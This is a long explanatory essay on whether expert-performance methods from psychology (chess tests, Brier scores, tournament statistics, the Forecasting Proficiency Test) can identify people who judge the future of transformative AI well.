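# Constructing representative tasks to measure expert performance in judging AI futures

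## The expert-performance approach and its tasks

The expert-performance approach is a research programme in psychology that identifies experts by measuring how well they perform, regardless of their credentials, experience or reputation. K. Anders Ericsson and Jacqui Smith set it out in 1991. Under this approach, people count as experts in a domain only if they repeatedly do better than others on a representative task. Such a task captures what is essential to performance in the domain, and researchers can give it to many people under the same conditions. Psychologists have built representative tasks for chess, typing, music, sport and parts of medicine.

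Whether anyone can build a representative task for judgments about the future of AI is a newer question. These judgments concern when transformative AI will arrive, how it will turn out, and what would change that. Transformative AI means AI whose effect on society would be at least comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Many people offer such judgments, and governments and companies act on some of them. The standing of the people who offer them rests mostly on their research careers, positions and reputation among peers, the same grounds that Ericsson and Smith came to distrust.

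### Experts who did no better

Most early researchers on expertise identified experts by asking other people. *The Influence of Experience and Deliberate Practice* (Ericsson, 2006) lists the usual criteria as social reputation, completed education, accumulated knowledge and more than ten years in the domain. According to *Deliberate practice and acquisition of expert performance* (Ericsson, 2008), researchers typically looked for expert doctors and nurses through peer nominations among highly experienced professionals.

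Other researchers then tested supposed experts on tasks from their fields. Experienced programmers did not always beat computer science students at programming tasks. Physics professors at Berkeley were not consistently better than students at introductory physics problems. Wine experts who could not see the label did only slightly better than regular wine drinkers at describing wines and telling them apart. In a psychotherapy study Ericsson cites, therapists with advanced degrees and decades of experience got no reliably better results with randomly assigned patients than novices with three months of training. General physicians even grew less accurate at diagnosing heart sounds and X-rays the longer they had been out of training.

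These cases are limited evidence against trusting reputation, because Ericsson collected them to make a point and says only that nominated experts "occasionally" turn out to be unexceptional. In other domains, reputation and performance agree. Ericsson points out in *An Introduction to the Second Edition of The Cambridge Handbook of Expertise* that chess masters almost always beat recreational players, and that medical specialists are far more likely than advanced students to diagnose a disease correctly. Reputation is therefore some evidence of skill, but how much depends on the domain. Ericsson names forecasting, along with picking stocks and treating psychotherapy patients, among the tasks on which recognised experts are sometimes no better than novices, which is a problem for anyone who consults experts about the future.

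### Three steps

In Ericsson and Smith's approach, researchers first look for performance that is measurably and repeatedly superior, and the people who produce it are the experts. Previously, researchers had picked the experts first and then studied them. *Prospects and limits of the empirical study of expertise* (Ericsson and Smith, 1991) divides the work into three steps, which *The Study of Expertise* (Ericsson, Charness and Anzai, 1990) had already outlined.

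The first step of the expert-performance approach is to analyse what experts do in real life and find tasks on which they reliably perform better in the laboratory. In the second, researchers trace the processes that produce the superior performance, for instance by having people think aloud or by recording their eye movements. The third is to explain how the performers acquired those processes. Psychologists have argued for decades about the third step, particularly about practice, but the first does not depend on the outcome of that argument. Researchers cannot trace or explain superior performance until some task shows that certain people really are better, so whether the approach can be applied to judgments about AI depends on finding such a task.

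### Choosing a move

The model case for the expert-performance approach predates the approach itself. In work published in 1946, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed chess players an unfamiliar position and had them think aloud while they chose the next move. A whole game makes a poor test item because it can take hours, no two games run the same course, and the result depends on the opponent. With a single position, every player can face the same problem and answer it in minutes, and analysis afterwards can establish which move was best. The researcher can then repeat the test with more positions.

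De Groot compared five grandmasters with five strong players of lower rank. *Expertise in Chess* (Gobet and Charness, 2006) reports that the grandmasters chose better moves and chose them faster but, surprisingly, didn't search deeper or consider more positions. The psychologist Dennis Holding later objected that such a small sample may have hidden real differences, and studies that included weaker players did find some. It is not in doubt that grandmasters find better moves, so his objection mainly affects the second step, explaining how they do it.

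Chess has been a successful research subject partly because it has an independent measure of skill, which most domains lack. The Elo rating, calculated from tournament results, puts masters at about 2200, grandmasters at about 2500 and the best players in the world above 2800. Researchers can therefore check a short test against years of play. Van der Maas and Wagenmakers (2005), in *A psychometric analysis of chess expertise*, did this with the Amsterdam Chess Test, which 259 players took at a Dutch tournament in 1998. The core of the test is two parallel sets of 40 positions. Players have up to 30 seconds per position, so a set takes at most 20 minutes.

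Blanch and Martínez reanalysed the results in *Age and skill in chess*. In a model that accounted for age, they found standardised coefficients of 0.79 and 0.84 between a player's Elo rating and accuracy on the two sets, where 0 would mean no link and values near 1 a very close one. The coefficient for a quiz on chess knowledge was 0.62, so playing well is linked to answering questions about chess, but less closely than to finding good moves. Ericsson, Perez and colleagues write in *The Measurement and Development of Professional Performance* that, in this line of work, 10 to 20 minutes of testing can approach the validity of measures based on 50 to 200 hours of tournament games.

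### A harder case

Representative tasks are harder to construct in sport than in chess. Good tennis players anticipate where a shot will go, sometimes before the opponent has hit the ball, but the result of a match also depends on strokes, fitness and the other player's form. *Using the ‘Expert Performance Approach’ as a Framework for Improving Understanding* (Williams, Fawver and Hodges, 2017) describes how researchers isolate anticipation. A player watches film of an opponent at the net, has to anticipate the type and direction of the shot, and decides on a response. The player answers aloud or by moving onto pressure-sensitive mats, and the researchers record speed and accuracy. De Groot could take his chess positions from the record of a game, but tennis researchers have to film the situations and choose the moments that matter, and the players don't face a real ball.

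Even a good simulation of this sort covers only one component of the skill. Williams and colleagues note that performance in team sports, the military and emergency medicine can't be measured in a single unit, because it has several components that may interact. They suggest testing one component, such as decision making, by itself. Someone who scores high on such a test is good at the decisions in it, but may not perform well in a real emergency room. Any task for judging AI futures will almost certainly also measure only part of the skill.

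### What "representative" means

For Ericsson, a task is representative if it captures the essence of performance in a domain. It may be the whole activity, like a 100-metre sprint, or a part of it, like returning a tennis serve. Harris and Eccles (2021) give both examples in *Training Derived from Expert Performers* and add that scores on the part should reflect performers' existing rankings. In practice, researchers look for critical situations, common or rare, where someone must act at once and the researchers can work out afterwards what the right action was.

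Half a century earlier, the psychologist Egon Brunswik had used the word "representative" in a stricter, statistical sense. He complained that his colleagues sampled people carefully but hardly sampled situations at all. An experimenter might test a hundred subjects on a single laboratory set-up and then generalise to other people and other circumstances, when the sample could at best justify generalising to other people. Brunswik's remedy, representative design, was to draw situations from the environment in which people live, much as a pollster draws respondents from a population. For a study published in 1944, an experimenter stopped one student at irregular moments of her day and asked her to estimate the sizes of whatever she was looking at, which gave Brunswik a wide sample of situations from a single subject.

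A task can be representative in one sense but not the other, as the Amsterdam Chess Test shows. The cognitive scientist bjbalas (2024) observes in *Science of Chess* that positions with one outstanding move are like puzzles, whereas in ordinary play several moves are often about equally good. Van der Maas and Wagenmakers included a second task, closer to ordinary play, in which players follow a real game and predict each next move, earning up to five points depending on the move's quality. But all 42 positions come from the same game, played in Copenhagen in 1986, so in Brunswik's terms the sample of situations is hardly larger than one. Blanch and Martínez found a coefficient of 0.74 between Elo rating and accuracy on this task, slightly below the figures for the puzzles, perhaps partly because the sample is so narrow.

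People who write forecasting questions about AI face the same two risks. They may write questions that are easy to settle but have little to do with what matters about AI, or a long list of questions that are all essentially the same.

### Reliability and validity

A test is reliable to the extent that it gives consistent results, so that people who do well today also do well next month or on a new set of items. A top score on an unreliable test may be luck. A test is valid to the extent that it measures what it is supposed to measure.

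Reliability depends heavily on the number of items. If *r* is the correlation between people's scores on any two items, and the items are all about equally good, then a test of *k* items has a reliability of

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The Spearman–Brown formula describes how a test's reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises as similar items are added. If each item is weak (*r* = 0.1), five items give a reliability of about 0.36 and forty give about 0.82. The Amsterdam data roughly fit this pattern. The twenty tactical positions in each choose-a-move set had reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.86, while the three parts of the 15-question knowledge quiz had reliabilities between 0.33 and 0.41.

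De Groot's method works well here because chess positions are easy to get in large numbers. Forecasting questions are harder to get, since each needs a real-world outcome, and their outcomes may be correlated. If AI progresses faster than most people expect for two years, a forecaster who is simply bullish will look highly skilled on fifty questions at once. Under the formula, those successes would count as fifty pieces of evidence about skill, when the true number might be closer to one.

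A test can predict one outcome well and still be invalid for predicting the outcome of interest. Ericsson and colleagues retell a report by Captain John Jenkins on the selection of pilots in the Second World War. Psychological tests predicted which candidates would drop out of the accelerated training programme, whether through poor flying, fear or their own request. Among the pilots who graduated, none of the tests predicted performance in combat "to any marked degree". This may be partly a statistical artefact, because candidates who failed training never flew in combat, and a correlation tends to shrink when the weakest people are missing from the data. The test developers had checked the tests against the result available to them, completion of the course, which was a poor substitute for combat performance.

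A later US Department of Defense project measured job performance more directly. Researchers gave thousands of enlisted men and women work samples, which are hands-on tasks taken from the actual job, while trained observers checked each action. Scores correlated only about 0.2 with ratings from the soldiers' own supervisors, which is further evidence against relying on reputation, or at least on superiors' impressions. However, the work samples mainly covered standard procedures, and researchers could not recreate war. Combat had at least happened before and left records to check against, whereas transformative AI has no comparable precedent. The expert-performance approach in its original form excludes such unique events.

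### The charge of narrowness

Critics have long said that these methods suit well-defined domains and miss skill in messier ones. Robert Hoffman, a psychologist who studies expertise, objected in 1998 that performance in some domains is hard to quantify. Peter Fadde and Gary Klein argued in 2010 that practice in Ericsson's style is limited to drills and is of little use in novel, changing situations. They were writing about training exercises, but their criticism also applies to tests. Superb performance on a fixed set of problems may be weak evidence of how well someone will cope when a problem changes partway through. As early as 1990, Ericsson and colleagues had themselves described the focus on stable performance as both a strength and a limitation.

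Harris and Eccles reply that a standard task can be flexible. A simulation can unfold differently depending on what the performer does, and its designer can vary the instances while keeping the class of task constant. For example, a nurse might face a sudden drop in a patient's blood pressure many times, each time in very different circumstances. Performers then can't memorise the answer, and their scores remain comparable.

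This seems right for nursing, where instructors have seen many such emergencies, agree about what belongs in the class, and know which responses help. The class is much less clear for transformative AI. It could be earlier technologies that changed the economy, past surprises in AI research, or political responses to new dangers. Each choice depends on a view about what AI resembles, and people who disagree about AI will disagree about that too.

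### What a judge of AI futures delivers

People who consult a judge of AI futures want to know by what year AI systems will be able to do most of the work that humans are now paid for. They also want to know how likely various outcomes are, such as a catastrophe caused by AI before the end of the century. Many of them intend to act on the answers, so they also ask about effects, for example whether a licensing law for the largest AI training runs would make such a catastrophe less likely, and by how much. Answers about effects are the hardest to score, because a country either passes the law or doesn't, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

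All of these fit into the form of probability forecasts. A date becomes a series of them (20% by 2030, 50% by 2040), and an effect becomes a pair, the probability of the outcome with the law and the probability without it. A single probability forecast is almost never simply right or wrong. Someone who gives an event 80% has allowed for its not happening. Over many questions, though, good forecasters can show themselves, and the most common measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over questions. Lower is better. For a forecast of 80%:

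The event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
The event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

A forecaster who says 50% to everything scores 0.25. (Some researchers add up the squared gaps for "yes" and for "no", which doubles all these figures.)

A little algebra shows why the score is useful, and also how it can mislead. Suppose an event has a true chance *p* and the forecaster states *q*. The expected score is then

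(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so a forecaster does best by stating an honest best estimate. The second term depends only on the question. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and less than 0.05 for an event with a 95% chance, so people who choose easy questions will look better than they are. A fair comparison needs everyone to answer the same questions, just as de Groot's players all looked at the same board.

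Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues used Brier scores in the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. They picked out the most accurate 2% or so of thousands of volunteers and called them superforecasters. The group kept its lead in later rounds, whereas lucky guessers would have fallen back towards the average. More generally, a superforecaster is someone selected by researchers for high accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on questions that resolved (received a definite answer) within about a year. Studies of AI forecasting often compare superforecasters with domain experts, who are chosen for their knowledge of the subject or work in it, regardless of their measured accuracy. Only the superforecasters have passed the kind of test that Ericsson and Smith asked for, and its questions were mostly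 about geopolitics and economics over the following months.

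## Why the outcome itself cannot serve as the test, and what a stand-in must do

In 1994 Ericsson and the psychologist Neil Charness set aside unique events, such as major innovations, because nobody can reproduce them on demand. Ericsson later explained that a single action, such as one great discovery, can't show whether the cause was stable ability, luck, or circumstances in which many other people would have done the same. The ancient Greeks solved this problem for runners by building straight, flat tracks and making everyone start at the same moment, so that any race could be run again.

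The target judgment is when transformative AI will arrive, how it will turn out, and what would change that. This outcome will happen at most once, and nobody can rerun it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence roughly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Because it has not arrived, the paper points out, no forecaster has a track record on it.

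Even after the fact, people may disagree about whether a predicted outcome has happened. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The choice between those definitions would largely determine which forecaster was judged most accurate.

Forecasts can also change the outcome. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about progress in computer chips. The industry adopted it as a roadmap and planned investment around it, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Warnings about AI could instead prevent what they predict. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 30% chance, the warning leads a government to pass a law, and no catastrophe follows. That forecaster gets a Brier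 score of 0.09, while a rival who said 1% gets 0.0001. The rival gets the better score even if 30% was exactly right for a world without the law.

If the catastrophe is human extinction, nobody will be left to compute the scores. Anyone who reads them will therefore live in a world where extinction hasn't happened, and where the forecast with the lowest probability always gets the best score.

### How many outcomes a comparison needs

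Even if the outcome arrived promptly, clearly and unaffected by anyone's forecast, it would still be very weak evidence about who had judged well.

Take a set of independent events that each truly have a 10% chance. One forecaster says 10% every time and another says 1%. When an event happens, the first scores 0.81 and the second 0.9801, so the better forecaster gains 0.1701. When it doesn't happen, they score 0.01 and 0.0001, and the better forecaster loses 0.0099. The average lead per question is

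0.1 × 0.1701 − 0.9 × 0.0099 = 0.0081.

So the better forecaster does slightly worse on nine questions out of ten and makes up for it on the tenth. That makes luck important. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, derives the spread of the difference between two forecasters' scores. If the true chance is *p* and the forecasts are *q* and *q′*, the standard deviation on one question is

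2 × |*q* − *q′*| × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) = 2 × 0.09 × 0.3 = 0.054,

which is almost seven times the average lead. Over *N* questions, the standard error of the average lead is 0.054/√*N*. A common rule of thumb is to take a lead seriously once it reaches two standard errors, and here that requires

*N* = (2 × 0.054 / 0.0081)² ≈ 180 resolved questions.

If anything, 180 questions is too few, because the observed lead would still fall short of two standard errors about half the time. The forecasters would need about 400 questions for it to reach two standard errors five times in six.

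The number of questions needed depends heavily on how far apart the forecasters are. If the rival says 30% instead of 1%, 36 questions are enough. If the true chance is 1% and the rival says 0.1%, it takes about 2,000. The number also depends on the scoring rule. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends the logarithmic score for small probabilities. This score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so it heavily penalizes forecasters for dismissing something that then occurs. In the example above, it cuts the requirement from 180 questions to about 100.

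For example, one forecaster might put the chance of a catastrophe from AI at 1% and another at 10%. Someone who starts out equally confident in both, and then sees no catastrophe, should favour the one who said 1% by about 52 to 48. If the catastrophe does happen, they should favour the one who said 10% by about 91 to 9. The outcome is therefore informative only if the catastrophe happens, and by then it's too late to choose whom to listen to.

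With more than two forecasters, the winner is even less likely to be the best. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated tournaments with 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate never won. The best forecasters gave nearly the same answers and got nearly the same score. The less accurate ones erred in different directions, and there were so many of them that a few erred, by chance, towards what actually happened.

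The paradox is weaker when even the best contestants make large errors, which seems more realistic for AI. Aldous also concedes that the simulated forecasters erred independently, whereas real ones read the same evidence and tend to err in the same direction. But small tournaments do have this problem in practice. MacKay won a departmental contest on the 64 matches of the 2010 World Cup by a margin of 0.002, and concluded that this was probably luck, since a convincing margin would have been about 0.02. In a simulated tournament of only ten questions, *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) found that honest, highly skilled forecasters finished behind lucky unskilled ones and behind skilled ones who exaggerated their probabilities.

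### Questions that share a cause

The calculation that gives 180 questions assumes they are independent, but questions about AI often depend on the same few things.

If the score differences on any two questions have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* questions carry only as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, 180 questions are worth fewer than ten. Adding more barely helps, because the formula can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which in this case is ten. For any number of such questions to be worth 180 independent ones, the correlation would have to be below about 0.006.

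How much this matters in practice varies a lot. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined language model tests that ask several questions about the same passage. On one reading test, accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error, so the test was only as precise as one with about a ninth as many independent questions. On another, the standard error rose by only 10%. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark for AI forecasting systems, treats its questions as independent and acknowledges that this could overstate confidence in its comparisons. It cites the variety of its topics as some reassurance, but a tournament entirely about AI would lack that variety.

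Forecasters can also deliberately exploit a cause that many questions share. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine someone in 2023 answering questions about American politics in 2025, when the presidential election is a toss-up. A forecaster who picks one winner and answers every question on that assumption has a 50% chance of an excellent score, and so a much better chance of coming first than someone who hedges honestly. The equivalent in AI might be whether scaling up existing methods will be enough to reach general intelligence, which Sarma and colleagues consider arguably the central disagreement in the field. A forecaster who assumed one answer throughout could rank first without being good at weighing evidence.

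### Five conditions

Since the outcome can't serve as the test, researchers need a stand-in task, one that they can score now and use in place of the target judgment. To do for AI futures what de Groot's positions did for chess, a stand-in has to meet five conditions:

1. Researchers can score it, because each item has a definite answer.
2. They can repeat it with new items under the same conditions.
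3. It separates people, so that scores differ by more than luck would produce.
4. It ranks people the same way again on another occasion.
5. Success on it predicts performance on the target judgment.

Carefully written forecasting questions are usually easy to score, although the easiest to score may not be the most relevant. They are harder to reuse than chess positions. A researcher can give the same position to new players for decades, but anyone can look up the answer to a forecasting question once it has resolved. Researchers can instead ask about past events and restrict forecasters to what people knew at the time. Paleka and colleagues found that when AI systems are tested this way, information about the future keeps leaking in. When they searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to dates before December 2018, the city's virology institute featured prominently, though it became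 widely known only after the pandemic began.

A question can reveal its own answer. Suppose researchers in 2025 reuse a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows that the researchers can already score the question can infer that she didn't live that long. Human forecasters could make the same inference, and they may also remember what happened.

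A task can distinguish skilled forecasters from less skilled ones only if its questions are neither too hard nor too easy. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), explain that the US intelligence tournaments used events that question writers thought had a 10% to 90% chance. The tournaments left out questions on which hardly anyone can beat chance, such as whether the stock market will rise tomorrow, and questions hardly anyone would get wrong, such as whether a nuclear war will kill 100 million people tomorrow. That made sense for finding skilled forecasters, but many people put the chance of an AI catastrophe well below 10%, and the tournaments didn't test whether anyone can tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance.

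The best evidence that forecasting tasks rank people consistently is that superforecasters kept their lead in later rounds. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) reports a similar result on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, where the gap between the 500 most accurate and the 500 least accurate forecasters persisted over several years. This result is weaker support if the ranking used scores from those same years, since selecting people by those scores would itself create some of the gap.

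### Why nobody can check the fifth condition directly

Chess researchers could check a 20-minute test against Elo ratings built up over years of play. To do the same for judgments about AI futures, researchers would need to know how well people make those judgments, and they can't learn that from a single outcome.

Suppose a thousand people take a stand-in task, and each also gives a probability that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100. The Brier score will rank them from highest probability to lowest if the catastrophe happens, and from lowest to highest if it doesn't. Comparing this ranking with their scores on the stand-in would show only whether people who are good at the task tend to be pessimists. Recruiting another thousand people wouldn't help, because there would still be only one outcome.

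Economists have a similar problem when they want to know how a childhood programme affects people as adults without waiting twenty years. Karger and colleagues point out that economists can use short-run results that correlate with the long-run outcome. Economists know about the correlation because earlier children have grown up, but there has been no earlier transformative AI from which to learn a similar correlation.

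This leaves indirect checks. One is to see whether people who do well on one-year questions also do well on five-year and ten-year questions. Karger and colleagues expect accuracy to fall as the horizon lengthens, and model it as

long-term accuracy = short-term accuracy × *d*^√years.

They try two values of *d*. With 0.75, forecasters keep about 40% of their accuracy at ten years and 13% at fifty. With 0.9, they keep 72% and 47%. Both values are assumptions, and the higher one rests on the authors' view that better scoring methods will slow the decline. Roughly speaking, long-range forecasts are nearly useless at the lower value and worth having at the higher one.

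Even good results on longer horizons would not show that short-term questions predict performance on the target judgment. Suppose scores on one-year questions have a correlation of 0.7 with scores on ten-year questions, and ten-year scores have a correlation of 0.7 with performance on the target judgment, though nobody can measure this second correlation. The correlation between one-year scores and performance on the target judgment could still be anywhere from about zero to one.

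Experts can also be tested in domains that resemble AI, such as earlier technologies or pandemics. Sarma and colleagues caution that someone who is well calibrated in one domain (events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time) may be badly calibrated in another. Karger and colleagues also propose practice in simulated worlds, including ones with runaway feedback loops. A simulation can be rerun any number of times, but its designer decides whether AI progress speeds up further AI progress, which is one of the main points of disagreement.

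Researchers can also check whether different measures agree. If two measures with different weaknesses pick out the same people, a flaw in either one is less likely to explain the result. For example, *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) combines 60 scores of a forecaster's written reasoning into one measure of quality and compares it with the accuracy of the forecasts, which is possible because those forecasts have resolved. For the target judgment, researchers could check only whether the measures agree with each other, and they might agree because they share a flaw. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasting communities and AI companies have overlapping social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors.

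All of these checks are better at exposing a bad stand-in than at confirming a good one. If the people who forecast best one year ahead were no better than average ten years ahead, that would be a strong reason not to rely on them for 2060. But if they still did better than average at ten years, we still wouldn't know whether they would do so on transformative AI.

### Whether anyone is an expert on AI futures

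A strict follower of Ericsson and Smith would say that there are currently no experts on AI futures, because on this view expertise is reproducible superior performance, and nobody has measured any in this field. Without such measurements, we can only go by reputation, which turned out to be a poor guide to the skill of psychotherapists and wine tasters. Some people may well be brilliant at judging AI futures, but nobody, including them, can know who they are.

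The risk theorist Nassim Taleb and his colleagues go further and object to any use of tournament methods for rare, extreme events. As Tetlock and colleagues summarise the critics' case, finding out who is well calibrated about such events may take centuries, and even then the evidence will come from a single run of history. For example, nobody will ever know how lucky the world has been to avoid a third world war so far. The critics would therefore work on guarding against disasters instead of estimating their probability.

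The strict view is right about what anyone has demonstrated, but it goes too far if it means that everyone's judgment is equally good. Nobody had set off an atomic bomb before July 1945, but it would have been strange to conclude that physicists could judge no better than anyone else whether one would work. The strict view also doesn't help people who have to make decisions. Tetlock and colleagues reply to the critics that society can't afford to guard against every conceivable disaster, and that choosing which ones to spend money on already involves judging how likely they are. People who refuse to estimate probabilities still make that judgment, but without stating it.

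A second answer, from Tetlock and colleagues, is that researchers can measure the component skills of good judgment, and that these are enough to justify some trust. On over 400 questions across four years, their programme's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower (more accurate) than those of a control group, rival research teams and a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. They compare the critics to someone who dismisses a 30% improvement in eyesight because people still can't see predators miles away.

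Other components can be tested without knowing the outcome. A forecaster who thinks that war within three years is less likely than war in one particular year of the three has made a mistake, whatever happens. Karger and colleagues add that decision-makers may not need long-range accuracy. Drawing on economic models, they argue that a series of good short-range forecasts can often replace a long-range one if people can still adjust their decisions as new information comes in.

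That proviso may not hold. Sarma and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and compress years of progress into months or weeks, perhaps inside companies and out of public view. Short-range forecasts would then help little unless forecasters spotted the change almost as it began, and nobody could adjust after an irreversible catastrophe. The case also differs from the atomic bomb, because physicists could measure the bomb's components and had a well-tested theory of how they combined. Nobody has such a theory for how AI research, economics and politics will combine. Tests of the component skills are therefore most useful for ruling people out. If someone does badly on next year's questions about AI, or gives probabilities that contradict each other, others have reason to discount their forecasts for 2050. Doing well is a reason to trust their forecasts more,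 but nobody knows how much more.

A third answer is that performance does not define expertise. Some definitions in *The Cambridge Handbook of Expertise and Expert Performance* rest on reputation and experience, but philosophers have developed more demanding ones. Alvin Goldman counts people as experts on a subject if they know much more of the truth about it than most people do and can apply that knowledge to new questions. On this view, a good track record is evidence of expertise but does not define it, so a domain can have experts before anyone has measured their performance.

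This fits much of what people want from AI researchers. An engineer can explain how companies train a model, or whether a proposed safety test is technically feasible, and others can check the answer without waiting for transformative AI. Knowledge seems to settle much less when experts judge AI futures. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had specialists and superforecasters discuss threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and neither group materially changed the other's views. If they had disagreed mainly because of differences in knowledge, four months of explanation should have narrowed the gap.

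Sarma and colleagues observe that even people who share a background, an employer and a body of evidence often disagree widely about when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be, so the dispute is not only between specialists and generalists. Outsiders can't use knowledge to decide which of these people to believe, since all of them have it. Under Goldman's account, outsiders could turn to track records, but nobody has one on transformative AI.

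## Laboratory tests of general forecasting skill

Nobody has a track record on transformative AI, but people do have track records on elections, prices and wars, and researchers can measure their general forecasting skill. Measuring it through tournaments takes a long time. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reports that the Good Judgment Project picked its superforecasters by rank after about nine months and more than 100 questions.

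The Forecasting Research Institute has built a test of forecasting skill that takes about an hour. Mark Himmelstein, Sophie Ma Zhu and colleagues presented it in a 2024 preprint, *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*. The test combines short forecasting questions with puzzles that have a correct answer, and it is probably the closest anyone has come to a forecasting equivalent of de Groot's work on chess.

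### Forecasts on a common scale

The forecasting questions ask for the value of some quantity on a future date, such as a price in dollars per gallon. Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues explain in *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency* that each person gives five quantiles, in rising order, instead of a single guess. A person's 95% quantile, for instance, is the value they think the price has a 95% chance of being below on that date. The five numbers show what the person expects and how unsure they are.

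The researchers score the answers with a rule called the S-score. Like the Brier score, it is lower for better forecasts, and people do best by answering honestly. For a quantile with probability *p*, the penalty is

*p* × the gap, if the outcome is above the stated number;
(1 − *p*) × the gap, if it is below.

Suppose someone's 95% quantile for the price of petrol is $3.50. If the price is $3.20, the penalty is 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015. If it is $3.80, the penalty is 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285, which is nineteen times as much. People could avoid the heavier penalty by always naming a very high number, but then they would almost always get a larger penalty for being too high. The expected penalty is lowest when the price has a 5% chance of exceeding the stated number.

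Some answers are in dollars and others in percentages, so Setti and colleagues divide each error by the standard deviation of the quantity's past values. A scaled error of 1 then means roughly the same thing for a petrol price as for an approval rating.

The main study had 1,194 participants and ran for seven weekly sessions, five of which included forecasts. The questions covered subjects including finance, politics, technology and energy, and resolved about a month after the last session. They ask about regularly published quantities, so researchers can reuse them with new dates. This largely solves the problem that a question can't test forecasting skill once people can look up the answer.

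### Puzzles with a correct answer

The rest of the test consists of cognitive tasks, which researchers can score immediately. In *fpt-battery*, the Forecasting Research Institute's free software version, people have 30 seconds to continue a series of numbers in one task and 45 seconds to apply decision rules to a table comparing television sets in another.

A third task measures denominator neglect, the tendency to be swayed by the number of winning cases and overlook the total number of cases. Helmer (2026), in *Denominator Neglect*, describes the task as 48 choices between two lotteries of gold and silver coins, one with 10 coins and the other with 400. The aim is to collect as much gold as possible, and people have only five seconds to make each choice. A typical choice might be between 2 gold coins out of 10 and 68 out of 400. The small lottery is better, since 20% of its coins are gold,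 against 17% in the large one. In half of the choices, the lottery with more gold coins has the smaller share of gold.

The updating task tests whether people change their minds by the right amount. The software shows two urns with 100 balls each. In one version, the first urn has 60 blue balls and 40 red ones, and the second has the reverse. The computer picks an urn and draws five balls from it, putting each one back before drawing the next. After every draw, people say how likely the balls are to be from the first urn.

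One of the sequences in Helmer (2026), in *Bayesian Update*, is blue, blue, red, blue, blue. A blue ball is 1.5 times as likely to come from the mostly blue urn (60/40), so each blue ball multiplies the odds on that urn by 1.5, and each red ball divides them by 1.5. If both urns are equally likely at the start, the correct answers are:

| Ball drawn | Odds on the mostly blue urn | Probability |
|---|---|---|
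| none yet | 1 | 50% |
| blue | 1.5 | 60% |
| blue | 2.25 | 69% |
| red | 1.5 | 60% |
| blue | 2.25 | 69% |
| blue | 3.375 | 77% |

In a harder version, participants estimate the probability that the next ball will be blue. After these five draws it is 0.77 × 0.6 + 0.23 × 0.4, or about 55%. Someone who goes by the share of blue balls so far would say 80%. The mix of balls in the urns also varies. With a 70/30 split, the same five balls make the mostly blue urn 93% likely, so a person who ignores what is in the urns will get at least one version wrong.

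Luck matters much less in tasks like this. With real events, it takes about 180 resolved questions to tell a forecaster who correctly says 10% from one who says 1%. In the urn task, researchers know the correct probability and can compare people's answers with it directly, so they would need only one answer to show that 1% was wrong.

### How much the scores predict

Puzzles about urns are useful here only if people who solve them well also tend to forecast real events well. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies of this. In a pilot study, 170 people recruited on Facebook took a long set of cognitive tests and forecast 15 quantities. Their overall cognitive scores correlated at 0.71 with their forecasting accuracy. In the main study, with 1,194 people and 36 questions, the correlation was 0.67.

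Squaring a correlation gives the variance explained, which is the share of the differences between people on one measure that the other accounts for. The cognitive tests therefore explain about 50% of the variance in accuracy in the pilot and 45% in the main study. No single task explains nearly as much. Helmer finds a correlation of 0.44 for the easier urn task, which is about 19% of the variance. Some of that overlaps with denominator neglect. After Helmer removed what the best denominator neglect items predict, the urn task's correlation with the remaining differences in accuracy was 0.29.

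The full test, which includes forecasting questions, does better. An early version of the preprint put the share at over 60% for the full test and about 40% for the cognitive tasks alone. The abstract of *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* has given 75% since at least the seventh version.

It is unclear how much of that increase is real improvement. Any accuracy score is partly luck, which no test can predict. If 80% of the variance in accuracy scores comes from skill and the rest from luck, a test that explains 60% of the variance in scores explains 60/80 = 75% of the variance in skill. The two figures could then describe the same result. The abstract refers to "variance in forecasters' accuracy" without specifying whether this means the scores people got or their underlying skill. Merkle and colleagues' correlations are with the scores people got, so the 45% for cognitive tests is a share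 of the variance in scores.

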